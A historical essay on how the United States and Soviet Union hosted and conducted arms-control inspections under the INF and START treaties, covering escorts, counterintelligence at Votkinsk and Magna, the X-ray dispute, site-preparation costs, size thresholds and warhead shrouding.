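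Lieutenant Colonel Robert Yablonski, a senior escort, later called the mock inspections one of the wisest things OSIA did, and thought it was in the American interest to make mistakes before the real visitors came. The rehearsals showed that OSIA had no resources of its own and had to persuade the military services to provide what it needed. They also showed that it needed separate networks of people for security and for transport and supplies. The escorts tried to treat inspectors the same way at every Air Force base. This consistency also helped security, since a Soviet team might have wondered why one base kept a door shut that another had opened.

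In rehearsals, American officers could test whether an escort would follow the rules under pressure. They were less able to predict what a Soviet missile engineer would notice in an American workshop, because they had spent their careers studying Soviet forces.

OSIA held a more public rehearsal in June at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, a depot for Pershing missiles. Officials flew American and Soviet reporters there from Dulles, as they would soon fly inspectors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*. Preparations had taken more than a week, so the exercise did not test how the base would cope with a few hours' warning.

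One exchange was a useful test of an escort's answers. A Soviet reporter asked where the nuclear warheads were. Colonel Thomas Brown, who managed the Pershing programme, replied that warheads were not treaty-limited items, meaning the weapons and equipment that the treaty bans or counts. He told the reporter, "You're not entitled to see them, and I'm not obliged to discuss them." The treaty supported Brown, since it eliminated missiles and launchers but let each side keep the warheads. Lajoie said the agency was about as ready as anyone could expect for something new.

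### Three visits to a factory in San Diego

General Dynamics had to receive inspectors at Plant 19, a 1.6-million-square-foot complex in San Diego where its Convair and space divisions both had production lines. George Roos, Convair's vice president for human resources, took charge of the preparations. He learned some Russian, took a course on the treaty and sent several key employees to a Washington think tank for a crash course on Soviet affairs. He then wrote a detailed plan for the visits. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* described how the plan had worked after three visits.

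OSIA had rehearsed for three months by 3 July 1988, when the government gave the company only four hours' notice. Officials telephoned at 3.30 a.m., Roos reached the office shortly after 5.00, and the Soviet team landed nearby at 6.30. The team leader spoke no English and the American officer who met the plane spoke no Russian, so Roos greeted the visitors until an interpreter took over.

In those four hours, employees opened a small complex in a company car park, with half a dozen trailers for sleeping and meetings and a large tent for meals. A company cook served up to four meals a day, including swordfish and sometimes borscht. The visitors asked for vodka, but the company refused. Each visitor received a San Diego Zoo T-shirt and four stamped postcards. Roos wanted to make each visit "a non-event" by treating the inspectors as distinguished guests. He believed that word of this reached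 Moscow and helped American inspectors there.

The hospitality also kept the inspectors in one place. Inspectors who ate and slept in the car park did not need a hotel or a restaurant, where escorts would have had more strangers to watch. They usually worked until 11 p.m. and started again at 4 a.m., so they had little free time anyway.

About 100 people took part in each visit, counting Soviets, American officials and company staff. That was about nine Americans for each of the ten inspectors, compared with two at Magna, but the visits lasted only a day or so. The Defense Department reimbursed the company.

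Inside the plant the visitors split into two or three groups and looked for objects the size and shape of parts of a ground-launched cruise missile system. They did not have "the run of the place", as an Air Force spokesman had put it in 1988. If the company declined to open a shipping box, for instance, an American photographed it with the Soviet camera.

The visits do not seem to have stopped much work. The first fell on a holiday weekend, when few employees were there, and production continued during the other two. The company must have lost some hours to escorting and preparation, but the newspaper gave no figure. General Dynamics was also lucky that it made the sea-launched cruise missiles, which the treaty still allowed, at Kearny Mesa, another site in San Diego. The inspectors had no reason to go there, and this probably protected the company's missile secrets better than escorts could.

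The newspaper reported no spying at Plant 19. Soviet teams went on to use all 60 of their short-notice visits in the treaty's first three years, at sites in the United States and Western Europe. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister who had helped negotiate the treaty, later wrote, in a passage Harahan quotes, that nobody on either side had complained that inspections had compromised security. He wanted more inspections and had reason to praise them, and a government may not know it has lost a secret. But a serious breach would have given the treaty's opponents in either country a strong argument, and they would probably have used it.

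### OSIA's counterintelligence office

The Joint Chiefs of Staff were uneasy about Soviet inspectors on American bases, which was one reason the officers who planned OSIA put it in the Defense Department rather than the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In January 1988 the Pentagon expected to employ about 400 people in "red" teams to inspect Soviet sites and "blue" teams to escort Soviet inspectors. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance* cited Pentagon sources who said the escorts would have some counterintelligence duties, to make sure that the visitors did not use inspections as cover for spying. It reported that American inspectors would themselves collect military and industrial intelligence.

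The escorts needed no extra legal powers for this work, because they already examined the equipment, watched the inspectors and handled their questions. By mid-March OSIA had chosen about 50 escorts for its three field offices. They trained with OSIA's own inspectors in a course taught by treaty negotiators, Soviet specialists and senior officials. Harahan describes such briefings in some detail but does not mention anyone questioning site staff after a visit. The FBI may still have done so, since it had good reason to ask staff what an inspector had lingered over and no reason to publicise the answers.

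Edward Curran, a senior FBI agent and one of OSIA's deputy directors, ran its counterintelligence office. Ritter, who volunteered to help set it up, admits he knew next to nothing about counterintelligence at the time. Curran's office concentrated on protecting Americans abroad, while the FBI, according to Ritter, handled counterintelligence against Soviet inspectors in the United States. The details in Ritter's memoir need some caution because it is one man's recollection after thirty years and repeatedly dates the first inspections to 1987 instead of 1988.

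OSIA told Ritter to leave the short-visit teams alone. It thought Soviet intelligence would have little chance to recruit an American inspector during such a brief trip, especially since the team stayed together. The same reasoning applied to an American worker who saw escorted Soviet inspectors for a day. Ritter focused instead on the Americans who would live beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and proposed random lie-detector tests and three more posts for counterintelligence officers.

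The Secretary of Defense approved the plan. Colonel Douglas Englund, one of the two officers in charge of the Votkinsk post, was furious and called it lunacy. Curran defended it in front of Lajoie, who proposed a compromise in which he would take one lie-detector test and then quietly end the programme. Englund accepted the three counterintelligence officers on condition that he could choose them and that they worked for him. Englund then took Ritter onto his staff and sent him to Votkinsk with the advance party.

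## American inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk

In January 1988, five months before the first American inspectors reached Votkinsk, the Los Angeles Times reported, based on Pentagon sources, that inspectors would collect military and industrial intelligence. The Pentagon and the State Department were still arguing about how many technical experts or intelligence specialists each team should include. The published report gave Soviet officials a reason to treat the inspectors as spies. The newspaper did not make clear whether "collection" meant anything more than writing down what inspectors saw on the job.

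### A secret city that still made missiles

Votkinsk, a city of about 100,000 people in the foothills of the Urals, was closed to foreigners. For many residents the Americans were the first foreigners they had seen since the early 1950s, when the German prisoners of war who helped build the town centre left, according to Scott Ritter's memoir in Truthdig. The city's missile plant had assembled three of the missile types that the treaty banned. It was still assembling the SS-25, a truck-launched intercontinental missile that the treaty did not ban, as Harahan explains in *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Lifflander, who worked at Votkinsk as an inspector, called the SS-25 the jewel in the crown of the Soviet strategic rocket forces. The Soviet team in Utah watched a plant that made rocket motors, but the Americans watched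 complete new missiles leave for units that would probably aim them at the United States.

Ritter (2022) writes in *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right* that Moscow had tried to avoid this arrangement. American negotiators first proposed monitoring the Votkinsk gates when the Soviet Union still hoped to keep some SS-20s in Asia. By Ritter's account, Soviet negotiators found the idea so intrusive that they quickly agreed to give up every SS-20 instead. In November 1987, weeks before the signing, they disclosed that the SS-25's first stage was almost identical to the SS-20's, and the two sides revived the plan. Ritter joined OSIA only after these talks, and Soviet leaders may well have had other reasons for giving up the missiles.

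Because the change came late, negotiators left many of the procedures for the Votkinsk gates until later, though they had settled those for short visits in detail. The inspectors and the factory's managers therefore had to work out together, while inspections were already under way, how to check a missile without exposing its design.

### Escorts, outings and the KGB

Department 162, directed by Anatoli Tomilov, handled the factory's treaty work, and his deputy, Vyacheslav Lopatin, was in charge of technical security. At first the Americans lodged in the city, and Soviet escorts took them to the plant by bus for each shift, according to Harahan's chapter, published online by the Federation of American Scientists as *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. The inspectors had no right to enter the plant. They watched the road and the railway from a compound of about two and a half acres, 50 yards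 from the main exit, and patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter. Soviet escorts and interpreters attended every measurement. The Americans also required their inspectors to work in pairs, which made it harder to approach one of them alone.

Off duty, inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres if the Soviet side approved the trip and sent an escort. Ritter remembered walking along the lake, browsing in shops and touring Tchaikovsky's birthplace. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse who arrived in February 1991, described a more confined life in a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors had to ask a full day ahead to leave the compound, and the hosts refused about as often as they agreed. Once out, inspectors had to keep to the place or activity named in the request. Both accounts may be accurate, since Ritter was describing the first months, when the team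 still lived in town. Sanders wrote her letter in November 1992, so the controls were still in place almost a year after the Soviet Union dissolved.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet engineers built the Americans' permanent dormitories and offices beside the factory, and the Americans flew in the furniture and equipment. The Soviets had bugged the new American embassy in Moscow, so a careful inspector would have expected listening devices at Votkinsk too, although no public source documents one there.

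Most of what the public knows about the KGB's work at Votkinsk comes from Lifflander. He had wanted to be a spy since childhood and wrote to the CIA at fourteen, but went to Moscow as a mechanic at the American embassy. He then spent two years at Votkinsk and later wrote a comic memoir. According to *A Tale of Love and Friendship* (Bodner, 2014), a review of the memoir, the local KGB assumed that all thirty Americans were spies. Connecticut Public's radio programme *A Conversation About Russia, the Cold War, and Espionage* (2015) introduced Lifflander as a suspected agent whom the KGB had followed everywhere. According to the memoir's description on ThriftBooks, an online bookshop, the KGB told the young women who escorted the Americans to watch for signs of espionage and wanted to know what the Americans' pink lawn flamingos meant.

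Lifflander also tells the story that comes closest to entrapment. According to the bookshop's description, the KGB began to manipulate the escort he liked best, and Bodner writes that Lifflander's future wife was supposed to monitor him for the KGB. They married, and he settled in Russia. These claims all rest on Lifflander's word, and he was telling a love story for comic effect, although this kind of surveillance would have been normal Soviet practice.

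Lifflander recalled that the Soviet Defence Ministry hired a group of young women with language degrees to work at the site, and that at least half a dozen marriages followed. He attributed this to the rush to staff the site and to the mostly male American team, which seems likelier than a plan to seduce inspectors. No public source names an inspector at Votkinsk whom the KGB recruited or blackmailed.

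Marrying a Soviet citizen could still harm an inspector's career. A 1998 Washington Post article, reproduced on the blog Progress Pond, cited government sources who said the CIA had sought to hire Ritter in 1991 and 1996, but turned him down both times after questions arose about his marriage to a former Soviet interpreter.

### What the Americans collected

Contractors filled up to 23 of the 30 American places. They came from Hughes Technical Services, which won a $1.8 million contract to run the monitoring equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They included engineers, electronic technicians, linguists and chefs. Lifflander worked as an inspector, janitor and chef.

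The military members looked more suspicious. Colonels Englund and Connell, who took turns in command, had both been attachés at the embassy in Moscow. Another officer, John Sartorius, had previously monitored Soviet communications. Stuart O'Neill, of OSIA's counterintelligence staff, was the first American to examine an SS-25 in its canister and the first to look inside an open one, according to Ritter. A KGB officer who knew this had good reason to be suspicious. But the American forces had few other people who knew both Russian and the weapons, and a counterintelligence officer's main task was to protect the inspectors. The officers' backgrounds show that they were able to gather intelligence, which is weaker evidence of spying than an order to do so would be.

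The Washington Post found in Marine Corps records that the CIA had given Ritter a classified commendation for his work at Votkinsk. The public does not know what he did to earn it. It could have been reporting on the factory or helping to protect the American team. Before the advance party left, Englund had told him to "keep your eyes open, your mouth shut". Ritter remembered this as advice to a novice who needed to learn how the site worked, but it would also have been suitable advice for an intelligence officer.

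Without breaking any rule, the inspectors could count the SS-25s leaving the plant, because they measured each railcar big enough to hold a missile. From a steady count, analysts in Washington could work out how fast the Soviet Union was building one of its most modern missiles, even though the treaty did not limit it. The Soviet side could not prevent this without stopping the inspections. It knew what the inspectors officially wrote down, because each government kept an original of the monthly report, but it could not control what they told colleagues at home.

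Much of what Ritter learned came from talking to residents and reading *Leninski Put'*, the local Communist Party newspaper, which had begun to investigate local problems under Gorbachev's policy of openness. He also kept an archive of the team's reports, and in 1991 he used both sources in a journal article about the plant's conversion from defence work. The Pentagon objected to his use of the reports, citing the treaty's secrecy clause. He reached a compromise over the article but gave up a planned book. The clause stopped protecting the host from publication when the United States left the treaty in 2019. Ritter then returned to the archive and published the book in 2022.

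Counting missiles and reading newspapers are different from covert collection, such as hiding a sensor, paying a factory worker for documents or making an approved instrument record more than the two sides had agreed. No public source documents any of these covert methods at Votkinsk. The CIA would probably have kept a success secret, but the Soviet side would have had good reason to publicise any hidden device it found, especially in early 1990, when the two governments were arguing over an American machine at the plant's gate.

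### The X-ray machine

The SS-25 left the factory in a canister inside a railcar, and from outside it closely resembled a packed SS-20. The SS-25's second stage was 3.07 metres long, while the SS-20's was 2.87 metres. CargoScan, a large American X-ray machine, measured the length and diameter of that stage through the closed canister, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

An X-ray strong enough to find the ends of a stage may also show the joints, the nozzle and the hollow core of the solid fuel, whose shape affects how the motor burns. Soviet officials worried that the image might reveal design details and that the beam might affect the fuel, Lifflander recalled in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* in The Moscow Times. In late February 1990 they objected to the arrangements for storing images on magnetic tape, for operating the machine jointly and for X-ray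 safety. American engineers could study a stored image for years. Joint operation would let the host check that nobody scanned more than the agreed part. Designers of later warhead inspections faced the same problem and proposed equipment that would show inspectors only an agreed answer.

The Americans had made the suspicion worse. According to Ritter, they lacked the detailed drawings that might have convinced the Soviets that the scanner would collect only what the treaty allowed. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty were using the delay to argue that the United States should leave it, so the inspectors were under pressure to start scanning.

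On 1 March a railcar carrying an SS-25 came out of the gate. The Americans asked to scan it, and the Soviets refused because they did not yet agree that the scanner was ready. Both sides watched over the railcar in a nearby building for eight days. Two American columnists claimed that Soviet guards drew pistols on the inspectors. Lifflander, who was there, wrote that the guards carried rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and put them on the floor while the two sides threw a foam football around.

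On 9 March the Soviets opened the canister at the Americans' request. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile, saw three stages where an SS-20 would have had two, and watched the railcar leave unscanned. Two more railcars left that day. Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, and officials from both capitals spent five days at the plant working out changes. Scanning began by the end of the month. Harahan writes that the changes met the Soviet concerns and still allowed the scanner to serve its purpose under the treaty, but he does not list them.

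The Soviets had let the Americans look at the missile's outer surface up close but still refused the X-ray. This gave away little, since the treaty already entitled the inspectors to have a missile canister opened eight times a year, and the casing reveals far less about a missile than an X-ray does.

### Two hosts under the same rules

The two governments gave each other's resident teams nearly the same rights. Harahan's history supplies most of the details in this table.

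| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Place | closed city of about 100,000 | open town of about 22,000 |
| Plant owner | the Soviet state | Hercules, a private company |
| Permitted products | complete SS-25 missiles | rocket motors |
| X-ray at the gate | from March 1990 | none |
| Permanent quarters | beside the factory | in a suburb about eight miles from Magna |
| Travel at first | 50 km, with approval and an escort | 50 km, with an escort |

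The Soviet security services worked in an easier setting than the Americans did. They had long kept foreigners out of Votkinsk, Americans were easy to spot in the street, and most residents depended on the factory for their living. The American government had to train a private company's staff and protect telephone calls across an open region. But the Soviet government also had to worry that the inspectors it sent abroad might defect. The Los Angeles Times reported that OSIA rehearsed what to do if one asked to.

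However, Soviet secrecy had left so little about Votkinsk public that the Americans could learn something from an ordinary walk or a local newspaper. This supports Shearer's point that inspection would teach Washington more than Moscow. Both countries had the same right to house inspectors beside a factory, but the Soviet Union stood to lose more from it, even with stricter controls on its visitors.

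Both the Soviet and American hosts risked retaliation. Ritter's jobs at OSIA included talking to the FBI's Salt Lake City office about how the Soviets were treating the Americans at Votkinsk. This suggests that the bureau took this treatment into account when it handled the Soviet inspectors in Utah.

### What hosting cost the Soviet Union

The only public figure for a Soviet cost is $27,000, from the X-ray dispute. The Defence Ministry, the factory's customer, had warned of fines for late deliveries. Lifflander wrote that the Soviets told the Americans the amount and asked, only half joking, whether they would help to pay, while Ritter remembered a bill. A fine of this kind moved money from one part of the Soviet state to another, so the country's real loss was the delay and the staff time spent on it. The money still mattered to the factory's managers because the town had only one industry.

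No published source gives what the Soviets spent on escorts, interpreters, KGB surveillance, the work of Department 162 or any changes inside the plant to hide things from the inspectors. Soviet engineers also laid the foundations for the X-ray building, added a railway spur and built a shielding wall, at an unknown cost. As in Utah, the inspecting side paid for the housing.

Moscow may well have spent less protecting Votkinsk than Washington spent protecting Magna, because Votkinsk was already a closed city with a KGB office when the Americans arrived. This is a guess, and nobody can test it without Soviet accounts.

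## Site preparation under START and the retreat from inspection anywhere

The INF rules protected American secrets partly by limiting Soviet inspectors to 31 listed sites. The Reagan administration had at first wanted what officials called "anytime, anywhere" inspection, in which American inspectors could go at short notice to almost any place in the Soviet Union where a banned missile might be. Officials backed away from the idea when they considered what Soviet inspectors could do with the same right in the United States.

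### The Froot Loops plan

Civilian officials in the Pentagon promoted the idea, according to a January 1988 article by the reporter Michael Gordon, a press clipping in the CIA file that holds Nitze's speech. Intelligence experts, military officers and government weapons developers then began to argue that it was undesirable. These objectors probably worked at some of the sites that Soviet inspectors would most have wanted to visit.

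In the summer of 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to give up all its medium-range and shorter-range missiles, and the administration relaxed its inspection demands. It explained that a ban is easier to verify than a limit, which is true because under a ban a single missile seen anywhere proves a violation. But the change also suited the Americans who did not want Soviet inspectors visiting.

In the autumn, the American negotiators in Geneva learned from a cryptic cable that Washington was reviving the demand. Colonel Robert Linhard of the National Security Council staff arrived in mid-November, less than a month before the signing, with a compromise that became known as the "Froot Loops plan". If Soviet inspectors asked to see a factory that made Froot Loops, a breakfast cereal, the government would consult the company and let them in, but it could refuse a request to see a highly sensitive site.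 Each country would keep a list, secret from the other, of places it would not open.

The negotiators in Geneva had doubts about the plan because it contradicted what they had already told the Soviets, and Moscow might put too many places on its own list. Some American sites were so secret that officials did not want to write them on any list that might leak. Refusing inspections was also a risk, because a Soviet team that asked for one site after another could have learned from the refusals which places mattered.

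Yuli Vorontsov, then the top Soviet arms negotiator, abruptly dismissed the plan, and the two sides settled for inspections of listed sites. John Adam, an engineering journalist, wrote in the Washington Post that participants said the government had rushed its analysis of some questions, including whether to allow inspections of suspect sites.

### The argument moves to START

Supporters of wider inspection worried most about hidden missiles. The Soviet Union declared about 650 SS-20s, while the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated 1,000 to 1,200, according to newspaper reports in the CIA file. The CIA's estimate was much closer to the Soviet figure. If the DIA was right, several hundred missiles were missing from the declaration, and inspectors who visited only listed sites would probably never find them. According to most internal American assessments, satellites and other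 sensors also had little chance of finding mobile missiles that Moscow wanted to hide.

Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, gave the same answer as Nitze, that Moscow could not test hidden missiles and they would soon lose their military value. This was reasonable for the INF Treaty, which banned all such missiles, but not for START. Under START the Soviet Union could keep some long-range missiles of each type, test them and train crews on them in the open, so a hidden missile of the same type would stay useful. Carlucci accepted that START needed stricter rules, and in February 1988 he agreed that it would have to let American inspectors visit any suspect missile site.

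By then the Soviet government was no longer the main opponent of intrusive inspections. Nitze reported in December 1987 that Moscow had accepted suspect-site inspections for START, at least in principle. In the separate chemical weapons talks, it had also accepted, in principle, inspections on demand with no right of refusal. American officials now had to decide whether they could accept such inspections at home.

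In 1989 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) what kind of "anytime, anywhere" inspections START might need and how many. One of the study's advisers was a former chief executive of Hercules Aerospace, which hosted inspectors at Magna. OTA concluded in 1990 that unlimited inspections might help deter cheating but looked impractical because they would maximise expense, disruption and the loss of secrets. Limited inspections could still give the United States more confidence than satellites alone.

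OTA also asked whether inspections would be consistent with the Fourth and Fifth Amendments to the US Constitution, which restrict searches and the taking of private property. The Soviet state owned its factories and could open any of them, but the owner of a private American factory might go to court over access that the US government had promised.

OTA suggested that a host could soften its refusal of an inspection request by inviting the inspectors to a related site instead. The host would arrange the visit to show compliance while revealing as little else as possible, although a host that was cheating could make the same offer.

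### What START finally allowed

OTA defined a suspect-site inspection as a search for illegal weapons at a place the treaty does not name. START, signed in July 1991, kept the term but applied it only to factories on an agreed list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* reproduces the American government's explanation of these rules.

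The suspect sites were plants that could secretly assemble mobile intercontinental missiles or their first stages. A factory joined the list if it began to make ballistic missiles at least as large as a mobile one, or if it had once made mobile missiles under monitoring and then stopped. The Americans insisted on stating that the two sides could also remove factories from the list. The statement had no legal effect, because they already could, but it assured companies that they would not have to host inspectors forever.

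Under START, each side could make 15 visits a year, including both suspect-site inspections and routine checks of declared bases. It could inspect any one suspect site at most twice a year. Inspectors could search the whole site, but only for mobile missiles, their first stages and the solid-fuel motors of those stages.

If a government saw something suspicious anywhere else, it could raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the two sides discussed problems with the treaty. The host could respond by allowing a "special access visit", but it could also refuse if it had something to protect, though the other side would then remain suspicious.

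| Arrangement | Where inspectors could go | Could the host refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| "Anytime, anywhere" | any site | no |
| Froot Loops plan | any site | yes, if the site was on its secret list |
| START suspect-site inspection | factories on an agreed list | no |
| START special access visit | other places | yes |

The United States also kept inspectors away from its most secret bomber, the B-2. START let inspectors check bombers mainly to see which ones could carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The United States had never tested such a missile from a B-2, and until it did, the treaty exempted B-2 bases from inspection, except for their weapons storage areas. In September 1991 the Americans showed Soviet inspectors B-1 and B-52 bombers, but no B-2.

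Either side could also close an air base to routine inspections for a time. American bombers also flew conventional missions, as they had in the Gulf War earlier that year, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to interrupt preparations for them. It offered to limit how often and for how long it would use this exemption. The Soviet side refused such wording because accepting it might look like approving American operations against other countries in advance. The host therefore had to give a reason for closing a base but did not have to describe its plans.

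START also let each side propose up to 400 inspectors for short visits and 300 monitors to live beside factories. A host could reject a proposed monitor for any reason, but it could reject an inspector only for a serious one, such as a criminal charge or an earlier expulsion. According to the American analysis, counterintelligence officers worried less about inspectors because inspectors stayed for less time and could not move about as freely. The treaty also limited how often each side could change its list, partly to limit the work of the FBI, which had to check the background of everyone on the Soviet list.

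Under these rules, the Soviets could have secretly assembled large missiles at a factory that had never made them, and American inspectors would have had no right to go in. The United States accepted this gap to keep Soviet inspectors out of its own undeclared sites.

### What it costs to prepare a site

Site preparation is everything a host does before a visit to protect its secrets. OTA expected it to be the largest expense of inspection under START. The cost might be only a few hundred million dollars if tens of American sites had to prepare, but it could reach tens of billions if many hundreds did.

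OTA gave no price per site, but on almost any reading of its totals, the average site is more expensive in the larger group. To illustrate with round numbers, if thirty sites cost $300 million and 500 sites cost $20 billion, the average rises from $10 million to $40 million per site. OTA did not explain why. One likely reason is that unlimited inspection would include intelligence centres and weapons laboratories, which contain more secrets than a missile depot does.

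The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published its study three months before OTA's and gave far lower figures. It put plans and shrouds at $50,000 to $250,000 a site, and modifications to a base at $250,000 to $1 million. The table applies both studies' figures to thirty sites.

| Estimate | Millions of dollars per site | Millions of dollars for 30 sites |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, plans and shrouds | 0.05–0.25 | 1.5–7.5 |
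| CBO, base modifications | 0.25–1 | 7.5–30 |
| CBO, both | 0.3–1.25 | 9–37.5 |
| Implied by OTA for some tens of sites | about 10 | about 300 |

OTA's implied figure is 8 to 33 times CBO's. CBO tried to count the full economic cost of inspections, including work by people the government already employed, so the difference does not come from leaving out their time.

CBO and OTA were probably counting different costs. CBO's figures fit a missile base where staff already know what inspectors will look for, so they write a plan, buy covers and perhaps move a fence or put up a wall. OTA's figure is large enough to cover much more, such as moving a secret project to another building, stopping production during a visit, or protecting the telephone lines of a whole district. The work on communications around Magna reportedly cost about $100 million, so three such places alone would cost about $300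 million. OTA consulted Hercules for its study and may well have known about that cost.

CBO's figures are therefore the better guide for an isolated base with a few sensitive objects, and OTA's are better for a site surrounded by other secret work. Neither office could check its estimate against experience, because nobody had yet hosted a START inspection. The totals still help to explain the retreat from inspection anywhere, since tens of billions of dollars for site preparation would have been many times CBO's highest estimate of START's one-time costs, $1.83 billion.

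### How a tape measure can keep a door shut

Like the INF Treaty, START had size rules that let a host prove an object was legal without showing it to inspectors. A container counted as large enough to hold a missile only if its dimensions were at least 97 per cent of the missile's. For example, if the smallest item that inspectors could look for was 10 metres long and 2 metres wide, they could look inside a crate only if it was at least 9.7 metres long and 1.94 metres wide. If a crate was 9.5 metres long, the host could let inspectors measure it and refuse to open it.

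Sometimes no single item was the smallest in every dimension. One missile might be shorter but wider than another, so inspectors had to compare a crate with each before ruling it out.

The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* sets out what happened when inspectors came to a building with a covered object inside.

1. The escort could let the inspectors measure the building or its doors. If a missile could not fit through the largest door, the inspectors had to move on.
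2. If a missile could fit, the inspectors could look inside from a place the escort chose. They had to be able to see the whole interior from there, but they did not necessarily have to go in.
3. If they saw a covered object, the escort could let them measure it with the cover on. If it was too small to be a missile or to contain one, the check was over.
4. If it was large enough, the escort had to remove part of the cover, or all of it if necessary.
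5. If the inspectors still could not tell what the object was, they could measure its outside, at points the escort chose.

The escort could skip the measuring and go straight to the viewing if, for instance, the object was plainly a boiler. The host always had to satisfy the inspectors in the end, but the treaty let it choose the method, so it could start with the one that revealed least.

A host could also prepare a building with these rules in mind. The treaty let inspectors measure a closed-off part of a room separately from the rest. A company could wall off part of a large workshop, give that part an ordinary door, and keep secret work there without ever showing it to an inspector. This was legal because a long-range missile could not fit through the door. CBO's estimate for modifying a base could cover this kind of construction.

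Negotiators knew how much depended on these thresholds, and they were still arguing about one in December 1987, two days before the INF Treaty was signed. The American Pershing II travelled in separate stages, while the Soviet SS-20 travelled in one piece, in a canister. Soviet negotiators therefore wanted to inspect any American building big enough to hold a single stage, but to let Americans inspect only Soviet buildings big enough to hold a whole missile. The Americans insisted on the same rule for both sides and got it shortly after midnight, according to Gordon.

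A similar dispute arose in the START talks. The Americans feared that the Soviet Union might ship rocket motors to secret assembly sites, and wanted the length limit low enough to catch a motor without the rest of its stage. The Soviet side agreed but said that for political reasons it could not write this into the treaty, which did not limit the number of motors. The treaty therefore refers to an "agreed percentage" of the length of a stage, but the two sides never agreed on one. Instead, each let the other measure the motor in one of its stages from end to end, and they used those lengths.

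### Counting warheads under a cover

START's hardest check was confirming that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. Inspectors had to see the missile's front end to do this, so size rules could not help. Each warhead sits inside a reentry vehicle, a cone that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere. An engineer can learn something about the cone's performance from its shape and surface, so neither side wanted the other to look at one closely.

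The solution was shrouding, covering an object so that inspectors can check its size or presence without seeing its design. The Federation of American Scientists has also posted the American analysis of this procedure online. For a missile in a silo, the procedure went roughly as follows.

1. The inspectors chose a missile and used a satellite receiver to confirm that the escort had taken them to the right silo.
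2. They watched from no more than 50 metres away, if the view was clear, while the host opened the silo and removed the front section. They could look inside any vehicle the host used, both before and after it carried the front section.
3. They examined the covers before the host put them on, and measured any hard ones. This helped them to judge whether one cover could hide two warheads.
4. They checked that the room where they would view the front section contained no other reentry vehicles, and then sealed or watched its exits.
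5. The host removed the missile's nose cone and covered each reentry vehicle, out of the inspectors' sight.
6. The inspectors looked at the covered front section for up to 15 minutes and counted the reentry vehicles.
7. They searched the room again, including the space under the nose cone, in case the host had taken one off.

If the inspectors counted one object too many, the host could say that the object was not a reentry vehicle, but had to convince them. Showing that it gave off no radiation was not enough, because a reentry vehicle counted under the treaty even without a nuclear weapon inside.

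Covering the reentry vehicles protected their design well. An inspector learned how many the missile carried, which was the purpose of the visit, and could infer their maximum size from the outside of a hard cover, but learned nothing about their surface or material. The inspecting side gave up little, because it could watch the front section or the exits at every stage.

Aircraft were more difficult because the features inspectors needed to see might be next to ones the host wanted to hide. The host could cover any part of a bomber as long as the features listed in the treaty stayed visible. Under the State Department's *START Treaty Annex 4 to the Inspection Protocol*, inspectors could not look at any part of a bomber's interior unrelated to those features.

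The strictest protection covered cruise missiles that might use stealth technology, meaning a shape and surface that are hard for radar to detect. At some bomber bases, inspectors searched storage areas for nuclear cruise missiles. They could measure up to three containers or missiles at a base and hold a radiation detector against a container. If the detector found a source, the host had to open the container. If looking inside did not resolve the question, the host could remove the contents behind a screen and cover them before the inspectors came closer, provided the inspectors could be sure that nobody had swapped them.

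If a cruise missile was already outside its container, the host had to let inspectors look at it but could refuse measurements and radiation readings if it thought they would reveal technology. The inspectors could then ask for a photograph, record their doubts and leave the matter to the joint commission. The treaty gave the host's secrets priority over a complete check in this case, but not for missiles in silos.

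Another rule could leave a check unfinished. If the equipment for the host's preferred method was missing or broke down through no fault of the host, the host did not have to use another method. A dishonest host might have arranged a breakdown, though the inspectors would have recorded it in their report.

### Help for the companies that had to prepare

Managers of a missile factory could take advantage of these rules only if they knew them. The Pentagon began the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP) in August 1990, eleven months before START was signed, at first to help defence contractors. Under the programme, security specialists from several government agencies survey a site with its staff, work out what inspectors could learn there, and recommend ways to protect it.

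Contractors needed this help more than military bases did. A base commander could get advice from the service's own security staff and had no competitors. A company had to protect government secrets as well as its own, and few employed anyone who had read an arms control treaty. At Plant 19 in San Diego, the job had fallen to a human resources executive.

Good advice could also save money. A manager who knew only that Soviet inspectors were coming might move a whole production line, while an adviser who knew the size rules might point out that the door was too narrow for a missile. Such savings could explain part of the difference between OTA's and CBO's estimates, although neither study says so.

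OSIA later ran DTIRP. In 1998 the Pentagon merged OSIA into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which took over the programme. DTIRP was needed for more than START because American chemical plants and civilian nuclear sites also had to prepare for international inspectors.

### After New START

New START expired in February 2026, ending the last treaty right the United States and Russia had to inspect each other's long-range nuclear forces. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020, when both sides suspended them because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. American and Russian missile bases therefore no longer have to prepare for each other's inspectors. They are also losing people who know how to prepare, since an officer who escorted a team in 2019 may well have moved on or retired.

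In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to inspect weapons without sending inspectors. Satellites would do much of their work, and the host would bring weapons into view when the other side asked.

The INF Treaty set a precedent for displaying missiles to satellites. For the treaty's first three years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union six times a year to expose all the missiles and launchers at an SS-25 base to American satellites, according to a Congressional Quarterly article in the CIA file. The SS-25s were normally kept in garages. START also let each side request such displays.

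Remote inspection would remove most of the ways a visit can leak a host's secrets. The host would not need escorts, background checks or a plan for every building, and the FBI would not need to follow inspectors. The host would still have to interrupt its work to display weapons, and it would need to cover anything nearby that it did not want a satellite to photograph. Rival satellites already pass over its bases, so the extra exposure would be small.

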